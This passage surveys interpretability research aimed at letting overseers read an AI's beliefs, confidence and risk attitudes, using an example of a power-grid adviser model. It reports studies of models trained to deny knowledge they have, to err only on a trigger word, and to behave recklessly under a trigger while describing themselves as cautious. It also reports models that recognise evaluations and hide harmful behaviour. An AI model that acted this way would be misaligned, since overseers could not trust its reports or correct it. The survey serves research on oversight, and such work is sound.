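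In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network uses such beliefs, which the 2024 experiments had not done. They used a transformer trained on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. The network tracked its beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of its activations. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those of an ideal observer with the new belief. This kind of steering was less effective for some other processes they tried.

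In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that the networks combine evidence from earlier positions in parallel, rather than working through the symbols one at a time as in the table. This gives a modified version of the ideal update.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on five hidden processes at once, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately would take only 10. The trained network used about 10. When the researchers linked the processes, so that separate tracking lost information, the network still tracked them separately at first and learned the links only later in training. An AI adviser with the same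 tendency might estimate each of two dangers well but underestimate the chance that they occur together.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied six open language models with up to about 9 billion parameters, rather than purpose-built networks. The researchers gave the models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models had to work out each process from the sequence alone. At the best layer, probes for the ideal beliefs reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers substituted a different belief at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief. Substituting a random belief did not have this effect.

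The substitutions worked best in the last third of the layers. After pushes at earlier layers, later layers often restored the old prediction. A causal test can therefore fail even though the model uses the belief.

Balcells and colleagues also found that a small readout from the activations usually predicted the next symbol more accurately than the model's own output did. Overseers hope to find gaps like this, where a model's activations contain better information than its output. But the researchers trained the readout on the true probabilities, which may account for part of its advantage.

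High probe scores need to be compared with a control. In the same study, probes scored surprisingly well on most processes even when the models read sequences with no long-range structure to track. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) reports a similar problem in ordinary-looking English. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions at every step. The direction usually stayed the same for about twenty steps, then moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small model trained on these documents tracked the hidden direction with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on documents in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same test. Most of the 0.49 therefore came from recognising the traces each direction leaves in the text, and only about 0.08 came from learning the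 order in which directions tend to follow each other.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Language models also have parts that seem to regulate their confidence in the next word. To predict a word, a model gives every candidate a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If something halves the scores, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model is less confident but ranks the words in the same order.

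*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons in the last layer that regulate the model's confidence. Just before the network scores possible next words, it rescales its activations to a standard size. The neurons add a large amount in a direction that hardly affects any word's score, so the rescaling shrinks everything else, including the parts that do affect the scores. When the researchers held the rescaling fixed, much of the neurons' effect disappeared. They found such neurons in several families of models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

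They also gave the early model GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 word fragments followed by an exact repeat. The model normally becomes very confident during the repeat. When they capped the activity of one of these neurons at its average from the first passage, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. The neuron lowers the model's confidence, which makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the penalty for confident mistakes. Other neurons adjust confidence by moving predictions towards or away from each word's overall frequency.

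*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account. It found three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. After the model was retrained to work without the rescaling step, the neurons no longer had their effect and the model became overconfident. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same confidence neurons, with similar properties, before and after models were trained to follow instructions, so these neurons don't explain why that training changes a model's confidence, as it did for GPT-4.

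These neurons regulate confidence only in the next word. The grid adviser could be unsure whether to write "low" or "small" even when it has no doubt about how great the danger is.

### Recognising what it doesn't know

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal activity that comes closer to representing what a model does and doesn't know. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, to find features that were active almost only for known names or only for unknown ones. A feature for unknown names responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan", while one for known names responded to "Michael Jordan".

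The researchers used these features to steer the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model on 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every question, and also made it claim ignorance about a famous player. Boosting the "known" feature made it invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The features also influenced how the model looks up facts. Boosting the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network.

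The pushes were about twice the size of the activations, so they show what the feature can do under extreme conditions. In a test closer to normal operation, the researchers altered the model so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction, and it declined far fewer questions. This is better evidence that the model ordinarily relies on the feature.

Features that make a model decline to answer are less useful for predicting its mistakes. Among questions that another Gemma model did answer, the best such feature separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an overview of the field, lists other signals that researchers have read from activations, including the type of error a model is about to make and whether a question has an answer. Probes can also estimate semantic entropy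 from a single run, without sampling many answers.

### Missing knowledge and chance

A 2% chance of a cascade could reflect an uninspected insulator that may be cracked, or unpredictable lightning. The engineers would want to know which, because an inspection could resolve only the uncertainty about the insulator. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from inherent randomness aleatoric.

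In ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability of the next word, so researchers have no labels showing whether a model's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from chance. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model is unsure of the next word and the large one is confident, the small one was probably missing knowledge. Linear probes on the small model's activations accurately predicted when the large model would be more confident, and probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others. But if the large model is missing the same knowledge, this method will wrongly attribute the uncertainty to chance. An overseer whose AI already knows more than any other available system has no larger model to compare it with.

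*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that apparent randomness can turn out to be missing knowledge, because two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate once a second is available. The paper also describes a mathematics question to which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy misses such errors, but in this case the model's activations lie close to a direction associated with uncertainty. If this happens often, probes could catch some of these errors.

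### Steering attitudes to risk

Researchers have also tried to find a model's risk attitude in its activations. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) inferred models' preferences from their choices in many comparisons between risky options, then looked for a direction in the activations that lined up with those preferences. It tested the effect of adding this direction while the models made risky decisions, judged how risky things are, and wrote about risk. The paper reports that the changed preferences carried over to tasks quite unlike the original choices.

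If a push makes a model see less danger, the model will take more risks even if its attitude to risk hasn't changed, so an overseer can't tell from its risk-taking alone which of the two the push affected. To find out, she could apply the push and repeat the lottery-ticket test of credence. If the model now switches to the ticket at a different chance of winning, the push has changed its credence. If only its choices between sure amounts and gambles with stated odds change, the push has more likely changed its attitude to risk.

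In experiments by Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues on enormous gambles, steering models' activations made them more cautious, but less so than training on worked examples did, and the effect varied between model families. An overseer therefore can't yet count on the effect across models and stakes. Even when steering along a direction makes a model more cautious, that doesn't prove that the direction is what normally makes it cautious.

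### Labels that people can supply

The main weakness of probes, when an AI knows more than its overseers, is that people have to supply the labels. Suppose the engineers label 1,000 past reconnections as dangerous or safe, and get 20 of them wrong. A probe that tracks the real danger agrees with 980 labels, while one that tracks what the engineers would believe agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the second. If the engineers find and remove the 20 mistakes, the two probes fit the remaining labels equally well. Either way, the probe can become a human simulator even if the adviser is honest.

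A probe, unlike a model in training, can only pick out what the activations already represent, which helps a little. If the adviser never works out what the engineers would think, the probe cannot find it. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they probably represent human opinions on most subjects.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid human labels altogether. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the activations for both. If a probe gives the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

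(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that assigns both probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. In effect, the method searches the activations for something that passes a consistency check. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the penalty unchanged, so researchers need another way to tell which end of the probe's scale means "true".

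A probe can have a penalty of zero without tracking truth. For example, it could give 1 to whichever statement the engineers believe and 0 to the other, or it could follow the opinion of a character in the text. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the formula can't distinguish knowledge from other features, and showed experimentally that the method tends to find whichever feature is most prominent. Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that even truth probes trained on labels could fail on negated statements.

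*MechELK* (2026) adds that the method of Burns and colleagues has trouble with multi-step reasoning. It proposes locating relevant features, testing them causally, and then using them to bring out hidden knowledge. It reports identifying such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. An overseer would also need to know how often this method reports hidden knowledge that isn't there.

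### Models trained to make mistakes

Researchers can test these methods by training a model to give wrong answers in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Even when the models answered wrongly, linear probes could usually recover the right answer, especially in the middle layers. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful cases, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

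The result on harder questions is encouraging because an overseer also has to train a probe on cases she can label and rely on it for cases she can't. But the experiment is easier than the overseer's task. A model that errs only when it reads "Bob" needs the right answer for all its other prompts, so it probably still computes it, but a model that has always predicted human judgements may never compute a separate right answer. How well a probe carries over also depends on how similar the new cases are. Probes that Balcells and colleagues trained on one hidden process read beliefs about similar processes well and about dissimilar ones poorly.

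Access to activations doesn't always give an advantage. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use knowledge that they denied having. One model gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers compared methods that examine activations with methods that use only text. In every setting, the most effective techniques involved writing the opening words of a reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to its activations. This result concerns facts that a model has learned to deny, and it may not hold for probabilities that a model misreports.

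The engineers could run their own version of the test on harder questions from old records. In some past reconnections, the engineers on duty judged the line safe, and investigators found the real cause of a failure only weeks later. The engineers could train a probe on routine cases and apply it to the adviser's activations on these harder ones, giving the adviser only the data available at the time and excluding any case it saw in training. If the probe's readings match the later findings rather than the original judgement, the probe is tracking more than human opinion. The test can't include dangers that no investigation has identified.

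## Putting a model's unfamiliar concepts into human terms

Engineers can train a probe only for something they can already label, so they can't use one to find out what the adviser's phrase "something like a cascade" refers to. They have to find the category in the adviser's activations, then describe it in words or learn to recognise it themselves.

The most complete attempt to put a model's unfamiliar concepts into human terms comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and taught some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

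### From activations to chess puzzles

AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how play could continue. In each position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had considered. They assumed that a concept is a direction v in the network's activations, as it is for a linear probe. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same point in a weaker one, the direction should satisfy

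v·z⁺ₜ > v·z⁻ₜ

at every step. Among the directions that did, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Nobody had to tell the method what any plan was about.

Many of the resulting directions represented ideas people already had, or applied to only one position. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used only positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the better one should score about 61% against the other.

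They then checked whether each concept could be taught. They collected positions in which the concept's direction separated the preferred continuation from a weaker one, and trained a much earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them. Before training, this student agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. Training on examples of a concept improved the student's play on new positions more than training on randomly chosen AlphaZero positions did. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

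The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's games through the network and derived a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set reproduced it more accurately than the human set did, however many directions they used. That removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

### What the grandmasters learned

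Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, with no concept names or explanations. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
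| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these gains and losses. The result is therefore less certain than the reported error suggests, though luck is still not the most likely explanation.

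A more serious weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group. The student network's gains could be compared with those from random positions, but no grandmaster studied such positions. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from learning that the puzzles had strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level look for strange moves anyway.

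In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up a queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the two plans have in common. Yet this grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two of four new ones, so people can apparently begin to use a concept before anyone has defined it.

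The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers tried to teach only the concepts that passed their filters. A rejected concept might have been familiar, useless, or too hard for the student network, and it might have been easier or harder for a person than for the network. The method also misses any concept that isn't a single direction. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, and cases in which the players chose safer moves than AlphaZero's. A safer move could reflect a different attitude to risk rather than a missing concept.

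### Splitting activations into features

The chess method needs a search that ranks good and bad plans. A sparse autoencoder needs only activations. It's a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each list of activations h from a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The strengths f can't be negative, and for any one input most of them are zero. Training minimises

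‖h − Σfᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣfᵢ,

where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises the use of many features. A researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the value of λ. She then reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, or has a language model do so.

The features depend on those choices, and even on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeated the training from different random starting points. In one comparison on the open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features turned up in both runs. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger dictionaries contained information that smaller ones lacked, but that their features still weren't basic units. For example, a feature for Einstein could be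 broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Some activations, such as those that record how far a model has got along a line of text, can be described either as a family of separate features or as one continuous quantity.

In the grid example, the size of the dictionary changes the probability. A small dictionary might have one feature for all twenty logged events in the adviser's category, with a rate of 2%. A larger one might have separate features for the cascades, the local outages and the voltage swings, with rates of 0.2%, 1.2% and 0.6%. Each rate is correct for its own event, but the engineers still have to find out which event the adviser uses when it refuses.

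Names are another source of error, because a person who sees a suggested name tends to find it apt. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a study that hid the official names of 100 of a model's concepts. For each concept, nine people saw only a list of words that were unusually common in texts where it was present, and wrote their own name for it. The ratio used to measure this is called lift. If "breaker" makes up 0.5% of the words in those texts and 0.05% of words in general, its lift is 10. When people independently choose similar names, the list suggests the same idea to all of them, but that could be a familiar idea whose boundaries differ from those of the model's concept.

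### Models that describe activations

Researchers have also trained language models to put activations into words. They record one model's activations, feed them to a second model in place of ordinary words, and ask it a question such as "What role is this model playing?" Because they told the first model which role to play, they can train the second to answer correctly. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this method in *LatentQA* (2024). In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found that models trained this way could recover facts another model had learned in training, even when those facts did not appear in the text the other model was reading.

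The second model has learned to describe activations in ordinary words, and it will do so even when those words don't fit. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that systems could do well on popular tests of such descriptions without access to the activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the second model's knowledge rather than the first's. If the second model was trained on many accounts of blackouts, it could easily describe the adviser's unfamiliar danger as a textbook cascading failure.

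Engineers could check for this by giving the describer activations from another night with the same background information about the storm. If it still reports a cascade, its answer is based on the background information. But passing this check wouldn't show that "cascade" is the right word, since the activations may represent a real danger for which "cascade" is only the closest term.

### Coining a word

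If no existing word fits, people can make one. In the paper that discusses move 37, Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word also helps by reminding researchers that they don't yet know what it means. A researcher who finds a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive will be tempted to call it the "sentiment neuron" and assume it matches the human idea of sentiment.

A model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. To coin a word, researchers add one more list, put the new word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair those requests with answers that have the property the word should stand for. Training adjusts only the new list, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

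In an early trial, Hewitt and colleagues made a word for the Gemma model's own concept of a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on the highest-scoring ones, using the lowest-scoring ones as examples to avoid. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in the new sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for extremely not "good" answers. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4. In response to the second request, Gemma refused to supply a recipe for tiramisu on safety grounds. This was informative because Gemma often gave its refusals very low scores.

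In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for a small Gemma model to represent seven properties, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They then asked Gemma a series of questions about each word and had a stronger model condense its replies into a definition. To test each definition, they used it in place of the word and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples was closed by the words and by their definitions.

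| Property | New word | Long definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence only | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A model can often explain a word it learned only from examples, but a reader can't tell whether the definition works just by reading it. The synonyms for the word that made Gemma say "like" more often were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none had much effect. The definition of the word for wrong answers went too far by asking for random words and misspellings as well as mistakes, and it produced worse answers than the word itself did.

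Some definitions work on models but mean something else to people. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of an early version of the one-sentence word, its list included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. This is a risk for overseers who use one AI to check another's explanation, because two models may agree about what a word means while both differ from the person reading it.

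People chose most of the properties in these experiments. The one closest to a machine's own concept was whether Gemini would rate an answer as more probable than a given alternative, which is hard to define in words. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a newly trained word, and 28% of the time when given five examples in its instructions. A trained word can evidently convey a concept that has no good definition, at least from one model to another.

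The engineers could train a word, such as "dorn", on the cases that fall into the adviser's category, then ask for the chance of a dorn before morning and the share of dorns that involve large transformers. If the adviser puts the chance of a dorn at 2%, but at 5% when the engineers replace the word with its definition, the definition covers more than the word does. The engineers would have to train the word rather than just start using it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites an earlier finding that machine translation scores nearly halved, on average, when a sentence contained a newly coined word instead of a near-synonym.

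### The part of a model that has words ready

A model can describe a concept only if the concept reaches the parts of the model that produce words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied which activations meet that condition in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They asked how a small change in a model's activations h at some layer would affect its final activations, either at once or later in the text. They averaged the answer over many positions in a thousand texts:

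J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

J, combined with the model's usual method for converting final activations into word scores, gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction. An activation that points along the direction for "France" makes the model more likely to output "France" at some point, whatever the context. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens and use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions.

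When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted. As it did so, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes showed that a model had recognised an evaluation, and removing these representations could bring out hidden harmful behaviour.

With the J-space suppressed, a model can still write fluently and understand its input, but has trouble with complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Two outside neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the research was still changing while they commented on it, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an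 open model.

Most of the features in a model's activations lie outside the J-space. If the adviser reaches a refusal through several steps of reasoning, its representation of the danger will probably pass through the J-space, where the engineers can look for it. If it recognises a dangerous pattern at a glance, as a person recognises a face, it may have no words ready for it. It may then explain the refusal by reasoning about what such a refusal usually means.

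The lens can also miss concepts that the model uses in reasoning. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, though the researchers have extensions for longer phrases. An unfamiliar danger might appear as "cascade", "between" and "drift", and the engineers would have to guess what those words mean together. As with sparse autoencoders, the result also depends on a setting, in this case the limit on how many of the lens's directions to combine when building an activation. There are many ways to combine them, and Gurnee and colleagues describe their limit as somewhat arbitrary.

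### Whether capable systems come to share concepts

All this would matter less if capable systems ended up with the same concepts as people. Wentworth and Lorell give a mathematical condition under which a concept can always be translated. A coin's bias is an example of such a concept. Once you know the bias, the result of one flip no longer helps you predict another, and you could estimate the bias from any large enough group of flips. If a concept has both features, then any other agent that makes the same predictions, and whose own concepts explain how the parts of the data are connected, must have the concept in some form.

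The severity of a storm probably comes close to meeting this condition, because instruments all over the grid register it. A danger that arises between two particular parts of the grid may not, since only a few instruments would register it. The proof also assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions, but engineers most need a translation when the adviser predicts things they can't.

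Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in a 2024 paper of that name. It holds that as neural networks improve, they come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, because they all learn from the same reality. The researchers compared vision and language models by checking whether the two treated the same items as close neighbours. Agreement rose as the language models improved, but reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether that was a lot. If the agreement is mainly local, as Gröger and colleagues found, two systems may agree about which nights on the grid are most alike but disagree about which ones count as "dangerous", and so give different probabilities of danger.

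Studies of chess support both sides of the dispute. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes can read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, even though nothing in its training encouraged it to play like people. This is good evidence that a task can lead people and machines to the same ideas. But Schut and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero has additional ideas. At one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and positions from human games along 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The number of directions is only a rough guide to the number of concepts, and it doesn't measure what human players had in mind, because both sets of positions went through AlphaZero's network.

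Hewitt and colleagues describe a different gap, in which changing one meaningless word in a request can drastically alter a model's answer and nobody can say why. They expect such cases to persist. On the present evidence, an overseer can reasonably expect to share most of a capable system's concepts, but not necessarily the ones that let it outperform her.

### Testing a translation

The engineers should test the translation before attaching a probability to it, whatever method they use. They can, for example, check whether it predicts what the adviser will do in new cases, as Spangher and colleagues did between language models.

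For rare events, a high rate of agreement can be meaningless. Suppose an engineer reads a translation of the adviser's category and goes through the 1,000 reconnections in the logs. She picks out 30, including 15 of the 20 that belong to the category. She and the adviser agree on 98% of the cases, but they would also have agreed on 98% if she had picked out none. The event she has in mind happens 3% of the time, but the adviser's probability for its own category is 2%. If she uses 2%, and each event she has in mind costs $40 million, she will put the expected loss at $800,000 when it is $1.2 million. Waiting costs $1 million, so she will decide not to wait when waiting would cost less than the expected loss.

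Engineers can also test a translation by changing the adviser's activations. If they have translated a direction correctly, strengthening it should raise the adviser's probabilities for that danger and its consequences. Suppose the adviser gives the danger a probability of 2%, and gives a loss of supply a probability of 100% if the danger occurs and 1% if it doesn't. Its total probability for a loss of supply should be about 3%. If strengthening the direction raises the danger's probability to 5%, the total should rise to about 6%, while unrelated forecasts, such as the price of gas, should stay the same. If the refusals stop but these probabilities don't move as expected, the direction probably means something else. The 2023 preprint on AlphaZero includes an intervention of this kind, but only for concepts that people had already labelled.

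The most demanding test is whether a person who has learned the concept makes better judgements. Suppose the danger has an 11% chance of occurring on one night in ten and a 1% chance on the others. If studying the adviser's cases teaches an engineer to recognise the riskier nights, she can forecast 11% or 1% instead of the 2% average, and her average Brier penalty will fall by 0.0009. She would need about 1,600 reconnections before that improvement reached twice its standard error. A grid with a hundred reconnections a year would take 16 years to produce that many, so the test would have to use old records. A second engineer should study the same number of randomly chosen cases as a comparison, which the chess study lacked.

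This test requires outcomes to check against, but nobody has to put the concept into words. The grandmasters were scored on whether they agreed with AlphaZero, which was reasonable because AlphaZero plays better than they do. An engineer scored on agreement with the adviser could learn its mistakes along with its insights, and would then confirm its 2% estimate whether or not it was right.

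## What models say about their own confidence and caution

The engineers could also ask the adviser how sure it is and how much risk it is willing to take, which would be much easier than offering it gambles or studying its activations. But the answers are useful only if they depend on the processes that produce its forecasts and refusals. A model trained on human text can write a plausible account of its own caution even if the account is false.

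### Describing a habit learned from examples

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained language models on examples of decisions that made some models risk-seeking and others risk-averse. When asked, the models described their own tendencies fairly accurately. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues explain that this is surprising because the training examples never described the model's attitude and the later questions gave no clue to it.

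Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk experiment with the open model Gemma 2 9B in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained it to prefer risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller sure one. They then asked whether it preferred risk or safety, how it had been trained to choose between lotteries, and how risk-seeking it was from 0 to 100. All its answers matched its training. A model that answered "risk" to everything would also get a perfect score, so it matters that Betley and colleagues trained some models to seek risk and others to avoid it.

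The result may still not be self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to take risks may also train it to describe itself as a risk-taker. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed direction to the activations was enough to reproduce the self-descriptions. Adding that direction could separately affect which lottery the model chooses and how it answers a question about risk, without the answer depending on how the model chooses.

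Self-descriptions are also less reliable when a trained behaviour appears only in response to a trigger, according to evidence cited in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). An AI adviser that is reckless only during ice storms might therefore describe itself as cautious.

Plunkett and colleagues designed a harder test that a model couldn't pass by repeating a stereotype. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary buyers. One buyer, Macbeth, always chose between condos that differed in five respects, such as ceiling height. A random weight between −100 and 100 determined how much he cared about each, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 of each buyer's choices but not the weights.

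The researchers estimated the models' weights from their later choices and asked the models to report those weights in separate sessions. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 without the training. At 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights. After further training on correct reports for half the buyers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

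Developers could train an adviser in the same way to report what drives its refusals, but it might learn to give correct reports without consulting its internal state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found this problem with ordinary training and addressed it by changing the internal state during training, so that the correct report changed with it.

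Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model predicts itself better than a second model trained on the same evidence. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), small Qwen and Llama models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. But in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues found that models generally learned to explain their own internal workings better than other models learned to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. Perhaps a good record of past behaviour is enough to predict behaviour, while a model's access to its own internals helps it explain its activations.

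### One push, two effects

If a model's self-description depends on its attitude to risk, changing that attitude should change both what it reports and what it does. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models played two games in which they could keep turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for a larger reward, at the risk of a loss. They also answered two questionnaires designed for people, one about personality and one about willingness to take risks.

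The researchers pushed the models' activations along directions built in nine ways. They counted a push as effective only if it had a far larger effect than random pushes of the same size. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test met this standard.

| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or personality types | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
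| The model's own bold and cautious choices | 16 of 16 | Weak, inconsistent effects |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The instructions seemed to affect both behaviour and self-reports, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues such as choosing larger quantities, and only 32% of it remained without those cues. The researchers also combined a direction that changed behaviour with one of opposite sign that changed self-reports. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, the model described itself as more cautious while acting more boldly, or the reverse.

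These results seem to conflict with those of Bozoukov and colleagues, who found that a direction trained to produce risky choices also changed the model's self-descriptions. The difference may come from the questions, since Bozoukov and colleagues asked directly about lotteries and risk, while the questionnaires asked about personality and everyday activities. Either way, if the grid adviser describes itself as bolder after retraining, developers still have to check whether it reconnects more lines.

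### Asking about a state that researchers created

Researchers usually don't know what internal state a model should report. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by creating the state himself. To find a direction for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activations when it was asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

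To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then name it correctly. The injection makes the model more likely to write "bread", so if it wrote the word first, it could detect the injection just by reading its own answer. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

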